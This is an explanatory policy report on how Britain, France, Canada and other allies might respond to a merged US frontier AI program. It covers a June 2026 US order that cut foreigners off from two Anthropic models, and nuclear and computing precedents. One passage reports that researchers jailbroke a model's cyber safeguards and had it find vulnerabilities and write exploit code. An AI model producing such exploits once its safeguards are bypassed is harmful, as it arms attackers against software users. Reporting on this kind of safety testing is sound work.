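# How US allies would respond to a consolidated American frontier AI program

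## What a consolidated US program would be, and what it would ask of allies

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence available at a given time. A handful of companies build most of it, and the best known are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They compete with one another and with Chinese developers. In a consolidated US program, the federal government would merge the leading American developers into a single effort that it owned or directed, which would end the competition among them.

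No such program exists as of December 2026. Its advocates mostly want to build the most powerful systems before China does, and they expect one project to be easier to guard than five. Some add that a merger would ease racing pressure, the incentive to cut safety work for fear that a competitor will get ahead. Some of the people, laboratories and machines the program would need are in Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Canada, and the governments there would have to decide how to respond.

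### The forms proposed

The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study how trade with China affects American security. In its November 2024 annual report, the commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of intellectual work. It requested long-term contracts and money for the leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. These measures are milder than the comparison to the US Army's wartime atomic bomb project suggests, since such contracts would leave the companies with their present owners rather than move the work into fenced-off state laboratories.

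Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his June 2024 forecast, *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, though probably without outright nationalisation. In his account, the laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, the cloud companies join them, and the government works with the result roughly as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also included allies, naming Britain because of DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of the chip supply chain.

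Aschenbrenner's version is a merger under federal direction, in which private companies remain in name but officials make the major decisions. In a full state program, the government would own the models and the computers and employ the researchers. A public-private partnership would be looser than either. The companies would keep their shareholders, and the state would contribute money, sites and security in return for a say. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a version that the United States would lead and its allies would share.

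The program's legal form matters less to allies than who decides which foreigners may use the models, and on what terms. Five competing companies have a commercial reason to sell abroad, and a single project would have a much weaker one. For that reason, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists reduced access for the rest of the world among the likely effects of a merger.

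### How far Washington has gone

At the end of 2025, the federal government was mainly a customer of AI companies. Trump had ordered the Department of Energy and several science agencies to adopt AI under the Genesis Mission, and in December officials went over the order with 24 technology companies (Long, 2025, *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives*).

In 2026 the US government also took on the testing of AI models. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier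 version of AI executive order* (2026). A separate measure that month cut foreigners off from two American models. Fortune (2026) described the testing arrangement as voluntary collaboration and quoted Trump as saying he had called off an earlier signing because he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". His concern that a three-month review would be too heavy suggests that he is not close to merging the companies under review.

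The details are harder to judge because the White House showed them only to selected companies, as Forlini reported in August in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). One reported provision bears on consolidation. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), a model under review would stay in a high-security environment for 30 days, with a detailed log of who gains access and limits on its use by the developer's own employees. If the review works this way, a company that submits a model gives up some control over which of its own employees can access it. This is a mild form of custody, because it ends with the review and the company chooses whether to enter.

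Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) reported in June that US officials were considering taking a stake in the industry. A minority stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would give the government a share of the profits and perhaps a board seat. It would not merge either company with its competitors, and it would give Washington little that it could not already get through regulation.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence". Federal agencies now use that term, or SI, for much of what other people call AI. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to self-police. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

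On 15 November, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration would name more than two dozen companies "national champions", including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its dispatch in CNA, *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. The fuller account in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* presents the plan as a sales campaign to win foreign customers who might otherwise buy Chinese products, rather than the step toward a state program that the title suggests. The champions could get faster export licenses, government support for their overseas operations and federal financing.

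The American AI Exports Program's *AI Consortia* page lists the same benefits for groups of companies that join to sell complete AI systems abroad. On 16 November, a day after the Journal's report, the Commerce Department named the first 33 of those groups. The Journal was probably describing the same program, although Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, wrote three days later as if the champions had not yet been named. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* counts 19 different companies leading the 33 groups. Selection brings them government help but does not guarantee a contract. So in late 2026 Washington was promoting many American suppliers at once. It already had some of what a consolidated program would need, such as early access to models and a say in choosing foreign customers, but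 it had not merged any companies.

### An American subsidiary and a French company

Google DeepMind and Mistral are the two developers in allied countries that a consolidated program would most obviously affect. DeepMind began in London and still has its headquarters there, but Google bought it in 2014, so Washington could bring it into the program by giving Google an order. Mistral, in Paris, has American investors but no American parent company, so Washington would have to buy it, hire its people away, persuade it to cooperate, or leave it alone.

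American officials already classify companies by their ultimate parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It exempts companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided they meet reporting requirements. The department also bars American subsidiaries of foreign companies from leading an export consortium. By this logic, DeepMind counts as American wherever its researchers work, and a Californian branch of Mistral would count as French.

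The department has specified the role it would give a company like Mistral. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the owner of any model in an American export package must normally be at least 51 percent American-owned and American-controlled. The exception is a "National Champion Enterprise", which here means a foreign firm, almost the reverse of the Journal's usage. Such a firm may provide the models, or most of the hardware, but only in a package for its home country and only if the Commerce Secretary finds that its participation advances the American national interest. Mistral's closed models could therefore go into an American package for France but not into one for Germany.

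The terms are easier to meet for open-weight models, which anyone can download. An American company that deploys and supports such a model can satisfy the ownership test in the developer's place. Many of Mistral's models are open-weight, so an American consortium could in principle export them without giving Mistral any role. These are export rules, and a consolidated program might write quite different ones, but under them allied firms can take part much more easily as local suppliers than as equals.

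Three things could happen to a firm in an allied country. The first is absorption, in which the US program takes control of the firm, or of its staff, models and computers. A program that absorbed Google would also absorb its subsidiary DeepMind unless someone stopped it. To absorb Mistral, the program would have to buy the company, which the French government could try to block, or recruit its staff.

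An excluded firm or country would have no access to the program's models and might also lack the chips to build its own. Washington could exclude Mistral by doing nothing. To exclude DeepMind, it would have to take in Google's American operations without the London laboratory. That seems a strange goal, but officials who distrusted foreign staff might partly exclude the laboratory by keeping it away from the most sensitive work.

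Partnership means that an allied state gets a recognised share in the program's costs, access or decisions, and its firms contribute under an agreement between governments. Officials also use the word for arrangements that offer much less. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) applies it to a deal that allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips to Qatar. Permission to buy chips is a valuable kind of access, but a government that wanted a say in what the program built, or a guarantee that its access would last, would need to ask for these explicitly.

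### Chips, weights and people

None of these outcomes has to apply to a whole firm at once. A frontier laboratory consists of compute, model weights and staff, and a government needs a different kind of power to control each.

Compute is the specialized chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. It is bulky, expensive and hard to hide. The state where a data center stands can inspect it or cut its power, and the state that controls the supply of chips can refuse to send more, though this doesn't affect chips already installed. But a customer can rent computing power from another continent. The November rule addresses this by requiring a license for advanced chips going to data centers anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of remote computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. A data center in France or Canada with a big Chinese customer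 would need American permission to expand with American chips.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. Copying the files leaves the original holder's version intact, and nobody can reliably recall a copy, so control over weights depends on secrecy. In September 2024, Belfield judged that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

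Most customers of a closed model never hold its weights. They send requests to a model that the developer runs, so the developer can cut them off at once without touching a chip or recovering a file. This makes foreign access to American models much easier to revoke than foreign ownership of American chips.

The law also treats chips and weights separately. An export control is a legal limit on supplying goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote one for the weights of advanced models, but the Commerce Department never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule that tightened the chip controls in November also removed the control on weights. An allied government therefore can't tell from the chip rules whether it will have the best models.

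Staff are the hardest to control. Researchers know which methods worked and the many that failed, and no government can confiscate that knowledge. A government can offer money and visas, require security clearances, or forbid a company to show certain work to foreigners. American export law already treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. But an American order to Google could not make a researcher in London move to California or stay at Google. Three researchers left Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023 to found Mistral. A program could therefore hold DeepMind's weights without many of the people who made them, and those people could work for anyone in Britain who could offer them the compute.

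### The requests and the possible answers

Under a consolidated program, the United States would ask different things of different allies. It would want Britain to let Google hand over DeepMind's models, and probably to accept American security vetting in London. It would want France to accept Mistral's exclusion or a role for Mistral limited to France. In Japan, South Korea and Canada, it would be dealing more with suppliers and customers than with one famous laboratory.

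Washington would make two further requests of every ally, because it already makes them. The first is to buy American technology. US diplomats will offer foreign governments what the Commerce Department calls a menu of the 33 export packages. The second is to help enforce chip export controls. The November rule requires foreign data centers and chip foundries to check who owns their customers, and the department has said that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips, or a lower standing in the American export control system.

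A government has four broad answers to all this:

1. Accepting. It lets the American decision about its firm stand, whether that is absorption or exclusion, and buys whatever the program is willing to sell.
2. Bargaining. It holds back something Washington wants until it gets terms, such as guaranteed access to the models. The thing held back might be consent to a takeover, or a supply-chain lever, meaning an input that the program needs and the ally can withhold, such as chipmaking machines.
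3. Joining. It enters a partnership, pays a share of the costs and submits to the program's security rules, which would probably restrict what its own firms could do outside the program.
4. Building a rival. It pays for a sovereign program, AI development that a state or group of states funds so that no foreign government can switch it off. This need not mean trying to lead. A fast follower stays a steady distance behind the frontier, which costs less and may be enough for most purposes.

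Joining is only possible if Washington offers it, while the other three responses are open to any government that has the means to pursue them. A government can also combine responses. It might bargain for access while funding a modest rival, partly to make its threat to walk away believable, or accept at first and start building after a bad experience. Its choice doesn't settle what happens to the firm. Britain could bargain hard, win guaranteed access to the models, and still see DeepMind absorbed.

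Much would depend on when an allied government decided. British consent matters far more to Washington while DeepMind's weights and researchers are still partly within Britain's reach than it would after Google had moved them.

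## The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from two American models

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government required a license before any foreign national could use two of the most capable AI models then on sale. It acted against one company over a security complaint and had no plan to merge AI companies. This is still the closest allied governments have come to being shut out of American frontier AI.

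### From launch to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to some members of Project Glasswing, a scheme that lets selected organizations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair flaws in software. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

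At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a license to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

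The order still allowed Americans to use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available worldwide.

The explanation came out over the following days. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and had used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, from firms including Nvidia and Adobe, also signed an open letter asking the government to drop the restrictions.

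Anthropic was also on bad terms with part of the administration. Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had earlier designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in late June the Pentagon and the National Security Agency still had to approve Fable's return, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A commentary published during the ban, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), called it plausible that officials used export law because they wanted Fable off the market for Americans too, which would mean that the order was not aimed at allies.

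Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick waived the license requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June, but only for organizations listed in an annex, and left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged. Anthropic described these organizations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The waiver also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

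### The law behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a single company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. Just Security pointed out that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that they knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

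He cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep American goods and technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. The order required the same kind of license for a British hospital as for a Russian spy agency. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the *Harvard Law Review* blog, called it odd that Commerce used a rule about a few hostile states to ban all foreigners.

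It is also doubtful that letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States covers technology and source code, but a Fable user receives only answers. Commerce issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules, and companies still rely on them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

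Commerce's best reply is probably that a user can extract some of a model's abilities through distillation without holding the weights. In distillation, a rival developer puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. According to the essay on the Harvard blog, this argument probably would not persuade a court. The export rules exempt compiled software from the ban on releases to foreigners, even though engineers can, with effort, work back from it to the source code.

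Members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department about the order on 18 June, in a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order before it went out and that the law did not require a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

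The order's weak legal basis gives an ally little protection. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it the same evening, as most companies would under threat of prosecution. A consolidated program could also exclude foreigners without relying on export law, because a government that owned the models could decline to offer them abroad.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on how it releases present and future models, and to report malicious activity. As Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out, Lutnick set no criteria for bringing the controls back and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic also promised American officials early access to its most advanced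 models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It made all these promises to Washington, and no foreign customer or government can enforce them.

Commerce may not need to send another letter to limit who can use a new model. On 26 June OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, and called this a short-term step. Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models, but within a month one developer had needed a license.

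### What governments said

The European Commission responded within two days. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). He added that the episode showed again why Europe needed more control over its own technology.

French politicians were much harsher, though most of those quoted were out of government and looking ahead to the 2027 presidential election. Gabriel Attal, the candidate of President Emmanuel Macron's party, said that "the AI wars have started". Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, which collected these remarks, argued that the order was probably a security measure and not a move against Europe. It still objected that Commerce had restricted access by nationality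 instead of by threat, so the order shut out French and British defenders but did nothing about American criminals.

Macron was milder, saying that broader access was in Washington's own interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be cut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026).

In Britain, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan used the shutdown to argue that the country must develop its own AI capacity, but did not mention Anthropic, Trump or the United States, according to TechYes (2026). Members of Parliament spoke more openly. Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, and the former security minister Tom Tugendhat blamed a British policy that put safety ahead of building competitive AI, as Nolan reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*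 (2026).

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when critical infrastructure depends on a single provider. The best-known Dutch reaction came from Geert Wilders, a party leader who could not speak for the government.

### What governments did

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The report rests on one unnamed source, but Britain got no exemption, despite its unusually close intelligence relationship with the United States and its own institute's testing of the model's safeguards. By 22 June the European Union was also lobbying for an exemption, Chandler reported in *Anthropic’s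 Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (2026).

The leaders of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June. Delegates there discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use the American models despite the ban. They raised it mainly with Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner, and had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The choice matters because approving a country gives its government some say over who uses the models. If Washington instead approves companies one by one, it can favor a French bank and refuse a French ministry.

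Macron pressed for European access and raised it directly with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as Bloomberg reported in *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, came closest to making an offer. She said that America had the models and Europe was becoming a leading market for industrial AI, so each had something the other needed, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Amodei proposed structured access to frontier models and a chip trade that excludes China. Carney, despite his warning about model risk, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition on AI, as The Indian Express reported from the leaders' lunch with technology executives.

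In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, but they made no commitments on access. Nine days later Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners", but they were American. On 30 June he dropped the license requirement altogether, so there was no ban left for an allied scheme to make exceptions to.

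Progress came within weeks, as Macron had predicted, but nothing public suggests that allied pressure produced it. Lutnick attributed the decision to a new assessment of the risks and to Anthropic's commitments. The outcome roughly matched what insiders had told The Next Web, that Trump would sooner lift the ban for everyone than make an exception for one country.

It is hard to find a budget, law or program that officials attributed to the order. The two measures that press accounts most often mention alongside it predate it. The Commission published its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter. The package aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centers, cloud services and AI, but the Commission had yet to confirm where the money would come from. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund also already existed. Sergey Lagodinsky,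 a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain, but the Parliament cannot start such a project alone.

The lack of funding is only weak evidence that governments would not pay, because eighteen days is too short to set a budget and the return of access removed the urgency. Their first response is more useful evidence: they immediately asked Washington in private to restore their access, even as their officials talked in public about building European or British AI.

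### Project Glasswing and the slower return of Mythos

Most people felt the loss of Fable 5, but Mythos 5 mattered more to governments because of its use in cyberdefense. A state that has to wait longer to find the holes in its power grid's software gives attackers more time to find them first.

Allies had uneven access even before Lutnick's order. Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organizations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water, health and communications systems, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). Early in June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to some Indian organizations, including government bodies. European banks had no access. Accounts differ on the EU itself. Reuters reported on 16 June that it was still seeking access, while AI Frontiers wrote three days later that it had obtained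 access about two months after the first American organizations. In both accounts, Europe was behind while Anthropic was still the one deciding who got access.

The ban also ended more slowly for Mythos. By 30 June, when the law no longer required a license, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some American organizations. It was still coordinating with the government about the rest of Glasswing, including the international partners. The next day it announced that access to both models was back but did not mention those partners. An ally could have the popular model again and still be waiting for the one its security agencies wanted, on terms settled between Anthropic and Washington.

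### How close this came to exclusion

Americans lost the models too, so until 26 June the order did not put foreign hospitals or banks behind their American competitors, which had also gone back to older models. In the ban's last four days, listed American organizations had Mythos 5 and foreigners did not, an inequality that a consolidated program could make permanent.

The shared loss also gave allies help they would not have next time. American developers wanted Fable back, and American security experts signed the open letter. Anthropic wanted its foreign revenue, so it negotiated every day of the ban for an outcome that also suited Paris and London, and it succeeded where Starmer's government had failed. Under a consolidated program, Americans would presumably keep their access, and the company that wants foreign customers would belong to the government that was denying them access.

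Users also had substitutes. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable for most purposes and free of controls, and open-weight models were only months behind. AI Frontiers therefore expected little economic damage in the short run. A program that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could withdraw all the leading American models together. Europeans would then be left with Mistral's models, which lag the American ones, and whatever Chinese developers chose to release.

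The ban on foreign staff was harder for Washington to maintain. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's employees before he exempted any foreign customer. AI Frontiers compared the ban to telling Anthropic to stop developing new models, because foreigners do so much of the work. A letter to Google with the 12 June wording would have barred most of DeepMind's researchers in London from models they had helped to build. A consolidated program would have to settle that problem at the start, and the people it most needed to keep would have some bargaining power.

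For these reasons, the reaction in June probably understates how strongly allies would respond to lasting exclusion. But it could also overstate their response, because the order came as a surprise. Lutnick gave allies no warning and no reason, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the administration's approach as volatile. A program that Washington announced a year ahead, with terms already offered to Britain and Japan, might cause less alarm even if it cut off more access.

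### Build or bargain

European researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about what to do. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin argued that Europe has to develop and run its own capable models because Washington can shut off American ones at any time, sometimes for obscure reasons. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", named after the European aircraft maker, with joint investment in large models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. She wanted it soon because latecomers would have little influence over the result.

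Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought more investment in European AI was the wrong answer, because Europe would not manage to build models that compete with Mythos or Fable. He wanted Europe to secure access to American models through contracts tied to investment in data centers and backed by credible threats over trade.

Much of this depends on whether Europe could catch up. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen supplied some of the best evidence for Röttger's plan, though he was not arguing for it. He said that Europe lacks large data centers and the electricity to run them, and that German power generation has fallen to its 1985 level. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen set a higher target by asking for several European providers, since companies may stop releasing open-weight models whenever it suits them.

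Builders can choose an easier goal than parity. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defined digital sovereignty as the ability to keep using critical technology during a conflict, which does not require making all of it. Sandra Wachter of Oxford told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify a race. On that view, following closely behind the leaders would be enough, at least for hospitals and factories. It would be less adequate for cyberdefense, where an attacker may have a model a year newer than the defender's.

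The June order exposed a difficulty with Röttger's plan. Anthropic's foreign customers had contracts and still lost access to the models. A developer can honor a contract only if Washington lets it, so the agreement would have to bind the US government, and allies would have to rely mainly on the threat over trade. No allied government is known to have made such a threat in June. Macron came closest when he said that nobody would buy AI that could disappear overnight, but he was predicting what customers would do and threatened no penalty.

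## Earlier cases in which Washington shut allies out of a technology

The June 2026 ban ended before any government had time to budget for a rival program. Earlier American refusals lasted for years, so they are better evidence of what allies do when Washington does not restore access.

### Britain and the atomic bomb

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb would need no more than about ten kilograms of pure uranium-235. Britain then began the world's first project to design one, code-named Tube Alloys. When Franklin Roosevelt proposed working together in October 1941, the British responded coolly because they thought they were ahead. American spending soon put the United States in the lead. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's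 early work was a "dwindling asset". At the start of 1943 the Americans stopped sharing most of their results with Britain.

Churchill regained access for Britain in August 1943 with the Quebec Agreement, which merged Tube Alloys into the Manhattan Project. Each country promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. British scientists went to Los Alamos and helped design the weapon. Canada, which supplied uranium and housed a joint laboratory in Montreal, got a seat on the committee that oversaw the agreement. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to continue full cooperation after the war.

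Congress knew nothing of these promises when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred Americans from sharing nuclear weapons information with any foreign country, including wartime partners. This is the closest precedent for absorption because Britain had put its discoveries and scientists into an American program in return for President Roosevelt's assurances, and three years later President Truman signed a law that overrode them.

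On 8 January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided that Britain would build an atomic bomb alone. They feared that the United States would return to isolationism and that Britain would stop counting as a great power. Clement Attlee's government hid the cost in other budgets. When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he reportedly found that nearly £100 million had been spent on the project without Parliament's knowledge. Britain tested the bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952.

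Britain also bargained in the meantime, with poor results. The American weapons program badly needed uranium from the Belgian Congo, and Britain had a claim to half of it. In January 1948 Britain gave up most of its share for the next two years, along with its veto over American use of the bomb, in return for information on a few topics. Talks on closer cooperation followed the first Soviet test in 1949. They collapsed after British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos who had passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

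Britain's 1952 atomic test did not restore American cooperation either. Four weeks later the United States exploded a hydrogen device, and Britain was years behind again. The cabinet approved a British hydrogen bomb in July 1954, and Britain first tested a successful design in November 1957. In July 1958 the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which Prime Minister Harold Macmillan called "the Great Prize". It still lets them exchange weapons designs and nuclear materials.

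Britain's own success did much to win the agreement. To permit it, Congress amended the 1946 law so that the president could share weapons information with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" toward its own weapons. Britain qualified because it had built them. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 also made Washington much keener on capable allies. Without that shock, Britain might have waited much longer than 12 years.

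The same law shut out Canada, which had uranium, trained staff and, from September 1945, a small working reactor. The Canadian government told Parliament in December 1945 that it had no intention of making atomic bombs, and it used its knowledge to build civil reactors. Britain, its partner in the wartime program, lost the same access on the same day and built its own bomb.

### France: warheads and computers

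France had no wartime agreement to appeal to. It tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960 and its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, despite open American opposition. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* attributes that opposition partly to disputes over NATO and partly to fear that a French bomb would start an arms race in Western Europe, or even a nuclear war.

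The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) made it formal US policy to oppose new national nuclear forces unless their owners assigned them to NATO and used them only for the alliance, "except when supreme national interests were at stake". Britain had accepted such terms for its American missiles, but French President Charles de Gaulle had rejected them.

Two French requests tested the order within months. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk urged quick approval of one of them, for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. He wrote that a refusal would cause French engineers little difficulty, but France was asking under a 1959 agreement with the United States and would think Washington had broken its word. The other request was for two computers, which no agreement covered. Rusk mainly wanted to know whether blocking the sales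 would slow the French enough to justify interfering in trade. He also wanted to know how far the sales would identify the United States as a major supplier or collaborator in the French weapons program, and he made no recommendation yet. An ally that wants lasting access to American AI could take some encouragement from his advice on the uranium, because he thought the agreement mattered even though Washington opposed the French program. But he also accepted that the amount of uranium was of marginal importance to that program.

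Washington then refused to supply France's atomic energy authority, the CEA, with large American computers for weapons design. This refusal lasted longer than the rest of the policy. In February 1970 Richard Nixon secretly decided to help with French missiles and, to a limited degree, with nuclear safety. He and his adviser Henry Kissinger thought a better French force would strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union. The French later asked for "negative guidance" on warheads. American scientists would hear what the French planned and tell them whether they were on the right track, which would have sidestepped the legal ban on handing over designs.

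Nixon told President Georges Pompidou in June 1973 that his offer of help carried no "political price", according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. But documents published by the Wilson Center show Kissinger proposing that summer to release information in "tid-bits", so that France would keep wanting more. He also hoped to play France off against Britain and so "keep Europe from developing their unity as a bloc against us". Even after an ally regains access to a technology, then, Washington may ration that access as a way to influence how the ally treats other allies.

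In the 1975 *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger*, Ford extended the missile help to a new French submarine missile but ruled out anything that would help France aim several warheads at separate targets. The computer ban was still in force. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, written the same year, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt explained that the French had ordered a CDC 7600, one of the most powerful computers of its day, because Kissinger and the Pentagon had led them to expect approval. Licensing officials balked because their written orders still forbade the sale. IBM also protested, because the government had steered it away from a similar sale the year before.

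*Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* (1976) recommended an exception. Kissinger argued that the French program was now so advanced that a refusal might slow it somewhat but would not stop it, and would offend a government that was moving closer to Washington. He wanted to wait and tell the French during a state visit, when the news might win their help with limits on nuclear exports. Of all these cases, his memo shows most plainly how an ally can regain access by building a rival, because Washington lost its main reason for withholding the computer once France could manage without it.

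### The Plan Calcul

Being refused the computers also helped persuade de Gaulle's government that France needed a computer industry of its own. General Electric had bought control of Bull, France's leading computer maker, in 1964, and the CEA's suppliers were now subject to an American veto. The government approved the Plan Calcul, or computing plan, in July 1966 and created a national champion, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII).

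The planners did not want a state enterprise, but *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study of the program's archives, found that the government ended up as CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer. CII struggled to win private customers. *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions*, a history of French computer buyers, reports that the three largest commercial banks never acquired a CII machine. Even the CEA, whose rejected order had helped start the plan, insisted on the most powerful computers it could get, whoever sold them, while regional universities took the weaker French ones.

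CII's first large model was an American design built under license, but by about 1970 it had its own Iris 80, which roughly matched two of the large models in IBM's System/360 range. IBM announced the successor range, System/370, in 1970. CII sold about a hundred Iris 80s, while its small Mitra 15 sold nearly 8,000 over its lifetime.

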